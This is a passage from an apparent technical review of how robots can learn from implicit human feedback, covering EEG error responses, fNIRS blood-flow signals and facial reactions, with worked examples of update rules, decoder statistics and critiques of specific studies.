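The robot, again NAO, sat facing the participant with three objects between them. In each round, the program secretly chose an object. Every 400 milliseconds, NAO then either turned its head towards another object or the person, or stayed where it was. When the participant felt ready to guess, they pressed a key. NAO looked back at them, and half a second later one of three lights on its forehead revealed the chosen object. If this did not match the guess, the decoder should have found an error response.

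The error response therefore came after the whole sequence of glances rather than after any particular one, and it did not show which object the person had guessed. The robot could only learn that its recent behaviour had led to a wrong guess.

Ehrlich and Cheng tested 18 people, but lost two people's data to technical problems and excluded three others whose decoders did not reliably beat chance after calibration. The remaining 13 had each played 150 calibration rounds. NAO had an 85% chance of looking at the chosen object at every step of these rounds, so people guessed correctly more than 95% of the time. The lights then showed a wrong object in 30% of rounds, which provided enough errors to train the decoder.

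Participants then played four runs of 50 rounds. They knew that their brain activity might change NAO's gaze, but not how. At the start of each run, NAO's gaze was completely random, so even a perfect observer would have guessed the chosen object correctly only a third of the time.

### The update rule over three rounds

NAO's gaze policy was a set of probabilities for where to look next. The program stored these by role (the chosen object, each of the two others, and the person) rather than by particular object, so what it learned in a round about one object could carry over to the rest. From each of these four places, NAO had four possible next moves, which gave 16 probabilities, all starting at 25%.

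After each round, the program updated them as follows:

new π(a | s) = old π(a | s) + α × R × n(a, s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of making move a while looking at s, and n(a, s) is the number of times NAO made that move during the round. The reward R is +1 if the decoder found no error response and −1 if it found one. The learning rate α was 0.1. The program then set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, and divided the four probabilities for each place by their sum so that they added up to 1.

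The following example covers only the moves NAO makes while looking at the person.

In the first round, the robot looks from the person to the chosen object twice and to another object, A, once. The person guesses correctly and the decoder finds no error. The probability for the chosen object becomes 0.25 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.45, and for object A it becomes 0.35. The other two stay at 0.25. Dividing by the new total, 1.30, gives about 35% for the chosen object and 27% for A.

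In the second round, NAO looks from the person to object A twice. The person guesses wrong, and the decoder detects the error. The program lowers the probability for A by 0.2 and then rescales the values. This raises the probability for the chosen object, even though NAO did not look from the person to it in this round.

In the third round, NAO looks twice from the person to the chosen object, and the person guesses correctly. But the decoder raises a false alarm, so the program penalises the gaze behaviour that helped the person.

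| After | Chosen object | Object A | Object B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Round 1, correct guess, decoded correctly | 35% | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Round 2, wrong guess, decoded correctly | 43% | 9% | 24% | 24% |
| Round 3, correct guess, false alarm | 29% | 11% | 30% | 30% |
| Round 3 if decoded correctly | 53% | 7% | 20% | 20% |

One false alarm undoes almost all the progress towards the chosen object. Ehrlich and Cheng set a high learning rate because each run had only 50 rounds, and they suggest that the high rate may have made learning unstable. Some pairs improved and then got worse. A lower rate would have made each mistake less damaging, but the robot would have needed more rounds to learn.

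The rule also rewards or penalises everything NAO did in a round. In the first round, it made NAO slightly more likely to look at object A, although that glance had not helped. Over many rounds, such errors should average out as long as helpful glances lead to correct guesses more often than unhelpful ones.

### How well the pairs did

In the three runs in which people pressed a key to guess, the decoder was right about 82% of the time. Ehrlich and Cheng divided each run into blocks of ten rounds. Within 10 to 40 rounds, the median share of correct guesses rose from chance to as high as 90% in the first of these runs, 70% in the second and 80% in the last. People also needed to see fewer gaze movements before guessing, with a median reduction of between 16% and 28% from the first block.

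The medians don't show how often individual runs failed. Ehrlich and Cheng counted a run as successful if the person guessed at least 70% correctly in three consecutive blocks. Ten of the 13 people had at least one successful run, but only two succeeded in all three of their runs. Of the 39 runs, 16 were successful. Some runs failed even though the decoder was right more than 75% of the time.

Pairs with more accurate decoders tended to guess correctly more often. The correlation was 0.71 in the first run, 0.79 in the second and 0.47 in the last, where it was not statistically significant. Part of this relationship may run in the opposite direction, because successful guessing would make the same decoder look more accurate. In the first run, the decoder had a sensitivity of about 75% and a specificity of about 87%, so it was better at recognising correct guesses than wrong ones. Its accuracy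 would therefore be 79% if people guessed correctly a third of the time and 85% if they guessed correctly 90% of the time.

### Did the robot learn the person's model, or the person the robot's?

The robot's behaviour must have changed for guesses to improve, because its initial gaze contained no information. But it did not necessarily learn what the person expected, because the update rule can produce a pattern even without useful feedback. If a broken decoder never detected an error, the program would reinforce whatever NAO did most in the early rounds. NAO's gaze could then become consistent by accident, and an attentive person could learn to read it.

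A control condition with random rewards would show how often this happens, but Ehrlich and Cheng do not describe one. The closest comparison is the three excluded participants, who played the same runs with poor decoders and did not notably improve. This suggests that the quality of the feedback mattered, but three people are too few to be sure, and they may have differed in other ways. Two had noisy recordings, and Ehrlich and Cheng suspect that the third was not concentrating on the task or not engaged in it.

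The gaze patterns that emerged provide more evidence. NAO mostly settled into one of two, which Ehrlich and Cheng call "fixation" and "nodding". In fixation, which occurred in eight cases, the robot kept looking at the chosen object. In nodding, which occurred in seven, it looked back and forth between that object and the person.

Fixation closely resembles what participants saw for 150 rounds during calibration, so when NAO returned to it, the robot had probably learned an expectation that the experiment itself had taught them. Nodding did not appear during calibration. Ehrlich and Cheng regard it as evidence of mutual adaptation, suggesting that people gradually found nodding useful and reinforced it through their brain responses.

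Nodding can also be explained without any change in the person's mental model. Ehrlich and Cheng point out that in both patterns, NAO looks most at the chosen object. Someone who started by guessing the object NAO looked at most would be right in either case and would never need to learn a new rule. Which pattern emerged may have depended on the glances NAO happened to make early in the run.

If people had been willing to learn any signal, less natural patterns should sometimes have appeared, such as NAO looking at every object except the chosen one, which would have been just as informative. Ehrlich and Cheng found no such patterns, so people's existing beliefs about gaze probably shaped the result. The evidence that the robot adapted to the person is stronger than the evidence that the person adapted to the robot.

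The participants may have learned too. NAO started every run with random gaze, but participants kept their experience from earlier runs. Most reached 70% correct by the second block of the last run, compared with the fourth block in the earlier two, possibly because they had become better at noticing a pattern as it formed. However, the overall share of correct guesses did not differ significantly between runs, so the faster improvement could be due to chance.

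In the third of the four runs, participants pressed no keys and only watched NAO make 15 gaze movements. Its gaze still settled into fixation with two people and nodding with one. This suggests a private guess can be enough to produce a usable response. Nobody recorded the guesses, so there is no way to check whether people were reading NAO correctly. Ehrlich and Cheng think 15 movements may have been too few for some participants to form a confident guess.

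Giving the robot a new partner after a successful run could help separate the robot's learning from the person's. If the newcomer could immediately read the robot's gaze, the robot would have learned something that people commonly expect. If only the original partner could read it, the pair would have developed a private convention, and the person would have done at least part of the learning.

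## Learning from recorded signals, and the effects of noise and delay

A robot can learn from a decoder that often misreads people, provided the misreadings are random and the robot tries each action often enough. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the decoder finds no error and 0 when it finds one. An acceptable action earns 1 unless there is a false alarm, so its average reward equals the decoder's specificity. An erroneous action earns 1 only when the decoder misses the error, so its average reward is 1 − sensitivity. The robot learns from the gap between these averages:

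gap = specificity − (1 − sensitivity) = sensitivity + specificity − 1

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.7, acceptable actions receive an average reward of 0.7 and erroneous ones 0.3, a gap of 0.4. A decoder that always outputs "no error" has a gap of zero, however high its accuracy, because it gives every action the same reward.

A single reward is either 0 or 1, so an average over a few of them can mislead. After n observations of each action, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its random deviation, is:

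√[(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + specificity × (1 − specificity)) / n]

At 0.7 and 0.7 this is √(0.42/n), and the gap reaches two standard errors after about 11 observations of each action. Even then, the worse action would look better by chance about 2% of the time.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Gap | Observations of each action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 48 |
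| 0.55 | 0.1 | 198 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. The decoder that Ehrlich and Cheng trained on NAO's head turns would need about 13 for two actions in one situation. A robot choosing among six actions in 50 situations would need about 3,900 if it learned about each combination separately. Neural networks can learn from fewer because they treat similar situations alike.

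More observations do not help if people are consistently surprised by a good action. Suppose an unfamiliar but efficient route surprises people 80% of the time, a familiar but slower one surprises them 10% of the time, and the decoder detects surprise with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7. The efficient route then earns an average reward of 0.38 and the slower one 0.66. Collecting more of these rewards only strengthens the robot's preference for the slower route. People might get used to the efficient route, which would raise its average to 0.66 as well. A robot that has already stopped using the route will not detect this change, so the designer may need to make it retry penalised actions occasionally.

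### A simulated arm trained on old recordings

Learning a complicated movement can take a hundred thousand steps or more. If a person gave one reaction every two seconds, 150,000 reactions would take 83 hours. Some researchers therefore use replayed feedback, supplying previously recorded brain signals to a simulated robot as it learns.

Akinola and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2021) had already used error-related potentials (ErrPs) in reinforcement learning. According to *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, earlier work of this kind mostly involved navigation or simple locomotion, often with few possible actions.

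Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a harder task. A simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle or some bread. The EEG came from 12 people in Ehrlich and Cheng's head-turning experiments. For each person, the researchers trained a neural network on the other 11, and it estimated the probability p that a recording contained an error response. The EEG reward was:

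r = 1 − p

A recording with p = 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2, and one with p = 0.5 gives 0.5. The program combined the EEG reward with the task's own reward, using a weight to set how much the EEG counted.

For comparison, the researchers trained the arm with two other rewards. The sparse reward counted only success and collisions. The dense reward also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path that the researchers had defined. Training lasted 150,000 steps, and the researchers reported the success rate for each third of it:

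| Reward | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sparse plus EEG | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Dense | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Kim, Shin and Lee describe the results with EEG as comparable to those with the dense reward, but individual runs varied widely. Late in training, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.39 with EEG and 0.45 with the dense reward. Because success rates can only lie between 0 and 1, spreads this wide mean that many runs had largely mastered the task while many others had hardly learned it. The EEG-trained arm also took no more direct a route than the arm trained with the sparse reward. The researchers had expected its route to be less direct than that of the dense-reward arm, since people may prefer a longer path that leaves more room around objects. Suzie Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback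 for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the same method and gives the same results.

Most of the decoders were right between 70% and 90% of the time. Ehrlich and Cheng reached only 69% with the robot, even though they trained and tested a separate decoder for each person. One possible reason for the gap is that Kim, Shin and Lee used two-second stretches of EEG, long enough to include the response to the red or green frame that followed each turn. A decoder that had learned to recognise that response would be of little use with a robot whose mistakes are not followed by a coloured frame.

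### How much the brain signal should count

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Hyo-Jeong Jang used a similar task and the same source of EEG with a different reward:

r = 0.5 − p

Here an uncertain decoder gives a reward of about zero, a probable error gives a penalty and a probable non-error gives a bonus. The total reward was the task's reward plus α × r, where α is the weight. After 250,000 steps of training, success varied with the weight:

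| Weight α | Average success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The best weight was 0.3, and a weight of 0.5 did worse than using no EEG. In the first study, which compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the highest weight gave the best results. The two formulas differ only by a constant, so they don't obviously explain this disagreement. Going from p = 0.8 to p = 0.2 adds 0.6 to the reward under either one. Subtracting 0.5 at each step leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if every attempt lasts equally long. It would matter if an attempt ended on success, because under the first formula the robot would keep collecting small rewards by taking longer to succeed. The constant can also affect how learning proceeds, even when the best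 policy stays the same.

The improvement from 0.22 to 0.37 could plausibly also be due to chance, because it is less than half of either standard deviation and the results do not rise smoothly towards the best weight. The arm trained with a weight of 0.5 had the fewest collisions, averaging 1.86 compared with 2.54 for the sparse reward. The researchers suggest that a strong brain signal makes the arm cautious. But the standard deviation of the collisions was above 15 with the EEG, so a few bad runs could have reversed the order. An arm that seldom gets as far as moving the can may also have fewer opportunities to hit anything.

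The best weight for the EEG reward should depend on the decoder. If that reward is informative, raising its weight helps the robot until its noise outweighs the task's own reward. A designer therefore cannot safely reuse a weight from either study for a robot with a different task, reward scale or user.

### Which recording goes with which action

The signals were recorded while people watched a robot turn its head, so they contain no reactions to a simulated arm coming too close to a bottle. The simulation therefore needs a rule for choosing which recording to use each time the arm acts, and its results depend heavily on that rule.

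Kim, Shin and Lee describe a buffer that fed "time-aligned epochs" to the decoder, while in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* the program streamed the recordings one after another. Neither these accounts nor the thesis gives a rule for choosing a recording of a wrong head turn when the arm makes a mistake.

The program may have chosen recordings by an unpublished rule. For example, it could have picked an error recording whenever the arm strayed from the ideal path and a non-error recording otherwise. In that case, the rule already determined which actions counted as bad, and the EEG only added noise to those labels. The experiment would then be a reasonable test of how well a learning algorithm copes with a decoder's real mistakes, but it would provide no evidence of what people expect from a robot arm.

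Alternatively, the program may have played the recordings in their original order, regardless of what the arm did. Good and bad actions would then earn the same EEG reward on average, so the arm could not learn from the EEG which actions to prefer. Any improvement would have to come from something else, such as added noise changing how the arm explores, the constant in the reward formula, or luck.

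A simple control would be to shuffle the recordings, so that they no longer had any connection with the arm's behaviour, and train the arm again. If the arm still learned faster than with the sparse reward, the content of the brain signal would not be the cause. The two papers and the thesis do not report such a control.

Replay also changes the effect of noise, because a decoder that does not change will misread the same recording in the same way every time. Each participant in Ehrlich and Cheng's experiment watched 500 head turns by the robot. If each of 150,000 training steps used one of a single participant's recordings, each recording would appear about 300 times. The arm therefore receives far fewer independent readings than there are training steps, but the calculation of 11 or 48 observations assumes independent readings. The learning algorithm adds to the repetition by storing past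 steps with their rewards and training on them again.

Replayed feedback also leaves out how a person adapts. Someone who watched the arm improve would come to expect better movements, and might respond more strongly to the remaining mistakes or stop paying attention. The recordings stay the same as the arm learns. The people in them had also expressed no preference about how much room an arm should leave around a cereal box. For these reasons, the claim that the arm learned "implicit human preferences" goes beyond the evidence.

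### Blood flow as feedback

A group at Tufts University avoided the matching problem by storing each brain signal together with the action the person was watching or controlling at the time. The group recorded the signals with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood flow in the outer part of the brain.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people during tasks with a simulated robot arm and two video games, landing a spacecraft and steering a bird between pipes. In some tasks, participants controlled the arm, spacecraft or bird themselves. In others, they watched a program that performed well until a randomly chosen moment and then badly for the rest of the attempt. When the arm performed badly, it either moved smoothly to the wrong place or moved jerkily and dropped or threw a block.

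Decoders trained on data from several people told good behaviour from bad with an average F1 score of 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The F1 score combines the share of true cases a decoder catches with the share of its positive answers that are correct. With three levels of behaviour to distinguish, the score was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing. Decoders did much worse on people whose data they had not been trained on. In the robot-watching task, the score for telling good behaviour from bad fell from 72% to 54% when the decoder had no training data from the person, and rose to only 57% after further training on a fifth of that person's data.

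The group's earlier report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), gave higher scores of 77% for two levels and 72% for three. It also reports that choosing a simpler set of features raised the score from 72% to 86%. Choosing features by how well they score can exaggerate performance unless the final test uses fresh data. Overlap may also have exaggerated the scores in the larger study, where the decoder examined 5 to 7 seconds of signal at a time and moved forward by only 1 or 2 seconds, so neighbouring stretches shared most of their data. If some of these stretches were in the training data and others in the test data, the decoder had an easier task than it would with a new recording.

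Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, then used recordings from 21 of these people to help train a simulated arm to find, lift and place a cube. The arm learned partly from its own attempts and partly from the recorded actions, which came with the decoder's estimate of how good they were. The researchers tried three uses for this estimate:

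- They added it to the reward for the recorded action.
- They added it to the action's Q-value, which is the learner's estimate of the total reward that will follow an action in a given situation.
- They used it to decide which recorded actions the learner should revisit more often.

Changing the Q-value worked best, alone or together with the other two. Changing how often the learner revisited actions gave a modest but fairly consistent benefit, while changing the reward made little or no difference. The researchers think the Q-value has the most direct influence on the policy. A changed reward affects one step at first, and the learner needs many updates to work out what it implies for earlier steps.

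Kim, Shin and Lee, by contrast, reported a large benefit from adding a brain signal to the reward, but the studies differ in many ways. The Tufts arm had less to gain from extra rewards because its algorithm already learned well from a sparse reward, by treating a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the cube ended up. The arm also received brain feedback only for a limited set of recorded actions. This feedback clearly helped only early on, and adding the recordings no longer improved learning once the arm was succeeding in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

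Santaniello and colleagues also ran a type of control that the EEG simulations lacked. They flipped some of the decoder's answers at random and trained the arm again. As the share of flipped answers grew, the benefit of changing the Q-value shrank towards the result without brain signals, which is evidence that the arm had used the content of the decoder's answers. The result is preliminary because each learning curve averaged only five runs and no person reacted to the arm that was learning.

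The decoder's training labels came from comparing the recorded actions with those of near-optimal policies, not from participants' own judgments. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have agreed with these labels. For example, someone might have judged an unusual but efficient movement bad because they expected it to fail, even though it was labelled good. Training on these labels would teach the decoder to overlook such violated expectations.

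### When the moment of the error is unknown

Most ErrP decoders analyze a stretch of EEG that starts at a known event, such as a head turn. When a robot moves continuously, there is no such starting point, because a person may notice a mistake at any moment. The decoder then has to check the EEG repeatedly for an error response, usually through a sliding window.

Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, studied this problem with ten people controlling a cursor in a video game. According to *Feel Your Reach*, a project on controlling artificial arms through EEG, researchers studied separate, clearly timed actions before continuous ones.

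In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (2019), Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz made a continuous decoder work live, which to their knowledge no one had done before. Fifteen people moved a real robot arm towards one of two targets by sliding a hand across a table. A box hid the hand from view, and the robot travelled three times as far as the hand. In 30% of the trials, the robot suddenly stopped following the hand and rose 5 centimetres. If the decoder then detected an error response, the robot came back down and the person regained control.

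The decoder examined a 450-millisecond window of EEG about 55 times a second. To avoid reacting to brief fluctuations, it raised an alarm only when two windows in a row exceeded a threshold chosen for each person. The researchers had trained it on the EEG from 300 to 750 milliseconds after an error, so a typical decision would come about three quarters of a second after the robot stopped.

It detected an error in 70% of the trials that contained one, and raised no alarm in 86.8% of the correct trials. Because trials lasted only 2.02 seconds on average, the false alarms in the other 13.2% amount to about four per minute. The researchers recorded these alarms without letting them affect the robot, to keep the experiment flowing. In actual use, the robot would have interrupted the person each time.

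The sensitivity is also somewhat overstated, because an alarm at any time after the error counted as correct, and the robot could stand still for several seconds. At four false alarms a minute, there is a 28% chance of at least one in any five seconds. Most of the detections cannot be due to chance, though, because every participant had a clear cluster of them within a second of the error.

How harmful the false alarms are depends on what the robot does with them. Suppose a robot makes one real mistake every ten minutes. For each real mistake, which it would catch 70% of the time, this decoder would raise about 40 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right. A robot that stopped at every alarm would be unusable, but one that learned from the alarms might still work out which actions are bad, because false alarms fall on all its actions while correct ones fall only on the bad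 ones. For two-second actions like those in the experiment, the probability of an alarm would be 0.57 higher for a bad action than for a good one. The robot would then need only about four observations of each, though it would take 40 minutes to make the mistake four times.

In the experiment at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) where a simulated robot named one tool and sometimes pointed to another, the decoder also worked in real time. It examined 0.9 seconds of EEG every 0.05 seconds, as Kim, Maurus and colleagues report in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*. They did not use its decisions to correct or train the robot. Its balanced accuracy of 91% applies to individual windows, of which there are 1,200 a minute. If the specificity were also a constant 91%, 108 windows a minute would be false positives. Because neighbouring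 windows share most of their EEG, these false positives would form a smaller number of longer false alarms. The study does not report the number of false alarms per minute, which could only be found by counting whole alarms.

Some participants said the simulated robot's jerky movements made it hard to judge where the arm was heading. A person might also approve of the direction at first, then change their mind when they saw the finger point. In such cases, one action could produce several responses, or a weak response spread over time.

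### Faster than the person's own reaction

In *EEG-based Error Detection can Challenge Human Reaction Time*, Wimmer, Weidinger and colleagues compared the speed of continuous decoding with the speed of people's movements. Nineteen people sat in a real glider wearing virtual-reality headsets and steered a simulated glider through a series of rings. Before 30% of the rings, either the ring jumped sideways or the simulated glider turned by itself while the person was flying straight or steering.

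The researchers did not tell people how to respond. Ten of them tried to correct the errors, and the researchers tested the decoders only on those ten. With decoders trained for each person, the results were:

| Error | Person moved the stick | Decoder found the error | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring jumped | 414 ms | 375 ms | 85% | 94% | 2.4 |
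| Glider turned in straight flight | 427 ms | 384 ms | 73% | 88% | 4.8 |
| Glider turned during steering | 419 ms | 385 ms | 66% | 85% | 5.9 |

The last column is calculated from the trial length of 1.5 seconds, counting one false alarm per affected trial. Wimmer and colleagues expect more false alarms in continuous use. Decoders trained on other people detected errors even sooner, after 345 to 368 milliseconds. However, for turns during steering, the decoder with standard settings raised a false alarm in about 41% of the correct trials, or roughly 16 per minute.

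On average, the personal decoders were 34 to 43 milliseconds faster than the hand. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels about 4 centimetres in that time, which could be enough to avoid a light collision if the arm could stop instantly. However, the analysis took place after the flights and used filters that work only on stored recordings. Live filters delay the signal, and Lopes-Dias and colleagues found that theirs shifted the peaks of the brain response. This delay could easily cancel a 40-millisecond lead, so the flight study does not yet show that a live system would react faster than the pilot. A decoder may still be useful for people who cannot move quickly. *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) extended continuous detection to people with spinal cord injuries, using a classifier that did not need training for each user.

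The timing of the brain response varies. In the flight study, one of its main peaks came at 345 milliseconds when people were flying straight and 390 when they were steering. Wimmer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the response came later when a jittering cursor made it harder to see when an error began. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* adds that the decoder could detect errors with and without jitter but could not distinguish the two conditions.

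Newer decoders may reduce repeated alarms. *NeuroDETR* (2026) describes networks that predict whole events, each with a start and an end, instead of classifying one window at a time. These methods are for EEG events in general, and their value for ErrPs in people watching robots is still unknown.

### Giving late feedback to the right action

By the time a robot receives feedback, it may have moved on. Deciding which earlier action deserves the reward or penalty is called credit assignment. How hard this is depends on the lag of the signal and on how quickly the robot acts:

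| Signal | Approximate lag | Actions taken since the cause, at two per second |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Up to half a second, plus the decoder's delay | 1 or 2 |
| Facial expression | Tenths of a second to form, may last several seconds | 1 to several |
| Blood flow | 5 to 7 seconds | 10 to 14 |

In the simulations with replayed EEG, the reward arrived together with the action, so the robot did not have to deal with the delay that comes with learning from a live signal.

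One solution is TAMER, a method Knox and Stone published in 2009 for teaching a program by rating its behaviour as it acts. The program learns to predict the ratings from the situation and the action, and then chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. Because people need time to respond, TAMER divides each rating among recent actions according to how likely each action is to have caused it.

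Suppose a robot acts once a second, and blood flow responds to a mistake after 5 seconds in a quarter of cases, 6 seconds in half and 7 seconds in the remaining quarter. When the decoder reports an error, the robot divides a penalty of −1 accordingly:

| Action taken | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds ago | −0.25 |
| 6 seconds ago | −0.50 |
| 7 seconds ago | −0.25 |

Over many mistakes, the action that caused the response receives 37.5% of the penalty on average. The actions immediately before and after it receive 25% each, and the next ones on either side 6.25% each. If the order of the actions varies, the misplaced penalties do little lasting harm, because the actions that did not cause the response also occur when there is no penalty. But if the robot always lifts a cup just before dropping it, lifting will continue to receive a quarter of the penalty however long training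 lasts.

A simpler learner might attribute each signal only to the action 6 seconds earlier, which would be the right action half the time. Suppose its decoder has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, half of all actions are wrong, and wrong and right actions follow one another at random. When the learner picks the wrong action, the decoder's output is unrelated to that action. The uncertain delay therefore has the same effect as lowering the decoder's sensitivity and specificity to 0.6 with no delay, and the learner needs about 48 observations of each action instead of the 11 it would need if it always picked the right one.

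The design of the Tufts studies made credit assignment easier. Once the program in the watching tasks began to behave badly, it continued until the end of the attempt, so actions from 6 seconds earlier should usually get the same label as the current one. A slow signal is well suited to detecting such a bad stretch, but much less suited to finding a single wrong movement among good ones. Santaniello and colleagues used 4-second windows in their 2026 study and list handling the delay properly as future work.

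A robot could also pause after each action until the response arrives. Waiting 7 seconds after each of 1,000 actions would add almost two hours to the training, and the pauses might surprise the person.

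## Facial and bodily reactions in controlled studies

A camera can record someone's face and posture from across a room, without the cap and electrodes that EEG needs. But surprised people often show very little, so a camera can miss their surprise.

### How often surprise reaches the face

In the textbook expression of surprise, the eyebrows go up, the eyes widen and the jaw drops. Rainer Reisenzein and colleagues tested how often this happens in eight experiments, reported in *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (2006). They led participants to expect one thing and then confronted them with another. Most participants were surprised, judging by their own reports and behaviour, but only 4% to 25% of them, depending on the experiment, showed it on their faces. Most of those only raised their eyebrows, and nobody showed the full expression.

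In a 2013 review of laboratory experiments, Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann found that amused people usually smile, but surprised people show the expected facial expression only in a minority of cases. Weak emotions and deliberate suppression did not seem to explain why the expression was so often missing.

Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues extended the criticism to other emotions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people express the same emotion differently depending on their culture and situation, and that one set of facial movements can accompany several emotions. A scowl, for example, can mean anger or concentration. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the debate had focused on six emotions and one stereotyped face for each. In their view, people reliably express dozens of states through the face,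 voice and body together.

An error detector can work even if people don't all express emotions the same way, as long as their faces change more often after a robot's mistake than at other times. But the link between mistakes and facial reactions may be weaker with robots than with people. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2020) cites research suggesting that people also use facial expressions to regulate social interactions. If so, they have little reason to frown at a robot that never responds to it.

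High scores on standard tests of expression recognition can therefore be misleading. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports that recognition systems can be up to 96.8% accurate, but that they learn from extreme expressions of a few basic emotions, and such expressions are rare in everyday life.

### From video to an alarm

A detector first reduces each video frame to a short list of numbers. OpenFace, an open-source program that many of these studies use, estimates facial action units and head position. Google's MediaPipe locates 468 points on the face, or describes the face with 52 values that could control an animated character. For posture, the *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* used software that tracks 25 points on the body, and calculated distances and speeds between pairs of points.

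A classifier then processes a few seconds of these numbers at a time. Cao and colleagues used a three-second window that moved forward by half a second, and labelled it as an error if any part of it overlapped with one. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Other researchers use recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one frame to the next. A longer window is more likely to contain the whole reaction, but it delays detection. Cao and colleagues therefore limited contestants to 12 seconds for errors judged against the system's design and 5 seconds for those judged from the user's side.

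Finally, a rule combines the classifier's outputs into a decision. In the 2026 contest, Parreira and colleagues took a majority vote over all the windows in a clip to decide whether a viewer was watching a failure. To decide whether a viewer expected a bad ending, they used the highest score from any window, because one brief, clear sign may be more informative than a sustained one.

A robot that responds live has to interpret a person's reaction before it ends. The system in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* classifies the person's face at every time step. It flags a possible error when more than half of the last four seconds look like a reaction to an error, so raising the eyebrows for only half a second will not trigger it.

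### Robots that make mistakes during a task

In *Head and Shoulders* (2017), Trung, Giuliani and colleagues programmed a robot to commit technical failures and violate social norms, and recorded the head and shoulder movements of the people interacting with it. Janssens and colleagues report that the robot was a NAO giving instructions for building with LEGO, and that a detector using these movements to identify the robot's errors reached an AUC of up to 0.66. The detector worked less well for norm violations and for people who were not in its training data. Some participants did not see the norm violations as errors, so they had no reason to react.

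In 2020, Dimosthenis Kontogiorgos and colleagues studied failures in conversation with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. They analysed head movements, gaze and speech, and found that observers could identify the robot's mistakes most reliably by noticing when the user was confused. In 2021 they compared these recordings with a negotiation task. According to Janssens and colleagues, the comparison suggested that non-verbal signs of emotion carry over between tasks better than what people say, which depends heavily on context.

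In 2022 and 2023, Maia Stiber and colleagues used a physical task in which a robot arm picked up objects on command. They trained a neural network to tell from facial action units whether someone was reacting to an error. Stiber later used recordings from this work to train the facial reaction detector for *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, in which a robot acted on people's reactions as they happened.

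In that experiment, 28 people worked with a robot arm. They built a bench from pipes that they asked the robot to fetch, and then told it how to sort food and office supplies into two boxes. The robot made two planned errors in each task, such as failing to grasp a pipe or putting a jar of nuts in the office box. In the assembly task, it made these errors only after the person had asked for at least three pipes, which gave the person time to form a mental model of the robot.

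For half of the participants, the robot monitored their faces and speech for reactions. If it detected one while moving, or within three seconds of moving, it paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person answered that nothing was wrong, the face detector became less sensitive for a while. These participants could also report errors themselves, while the other half worked with a robot that relied entirely on such reports.

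| Average delay after the error | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that relied on reports | 11.2 s | 6.7 s |
| Robot that also read reactions, all detections | 9.0 s | 4.8 s |
| The same robot, errors detected from a reaction | 7.7 s | 5.4 s |
| The same robot, errors reported by the person | 9.8 s | 4.0 s |

The robot that read reactions caught every error, but it needed people's reports to do so. Reactions accounted for 38.5% of its detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task. Some of these reactions were remarks, so the face alone triggered about 23% of all detections in assembly and 46% in packing. The difference may be because people had nothing else to do during packing, whereas in assembly they were often looking at their own work.

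This robot was also faster partly because people reported errors sooner when they worked with it, by about 1.5 seconds in assembly and 2.7 seconds in packing. The assembly difference would fall just short of statistical significance in a two-sided test. The researchers think the robot's questions may have prompted people to speak up earlier. In packing, people's reports came sooner on average than detections from their reactions, but the two averages cover different errors, so they do not show which would have been faster for the same error.

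The robot's questions also helped clarify ambiguous facial expressions. One participant had not planned to report an error because they doubted the robot could fix it, but did so when the robot asked. When people reported errors or answered questions, they often volunteered what they had expected (for example, that an object belonged in the food box), which the robot could not have learned from a frown.

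Participants generally took the robot's unnecessary questions well, and they rated it higher as a teammate when it read their reactions. But the study does not report how many unnecessary questions the robot asked, and the session lasted only about 50 minutes, so a worker might be less patient after a week.

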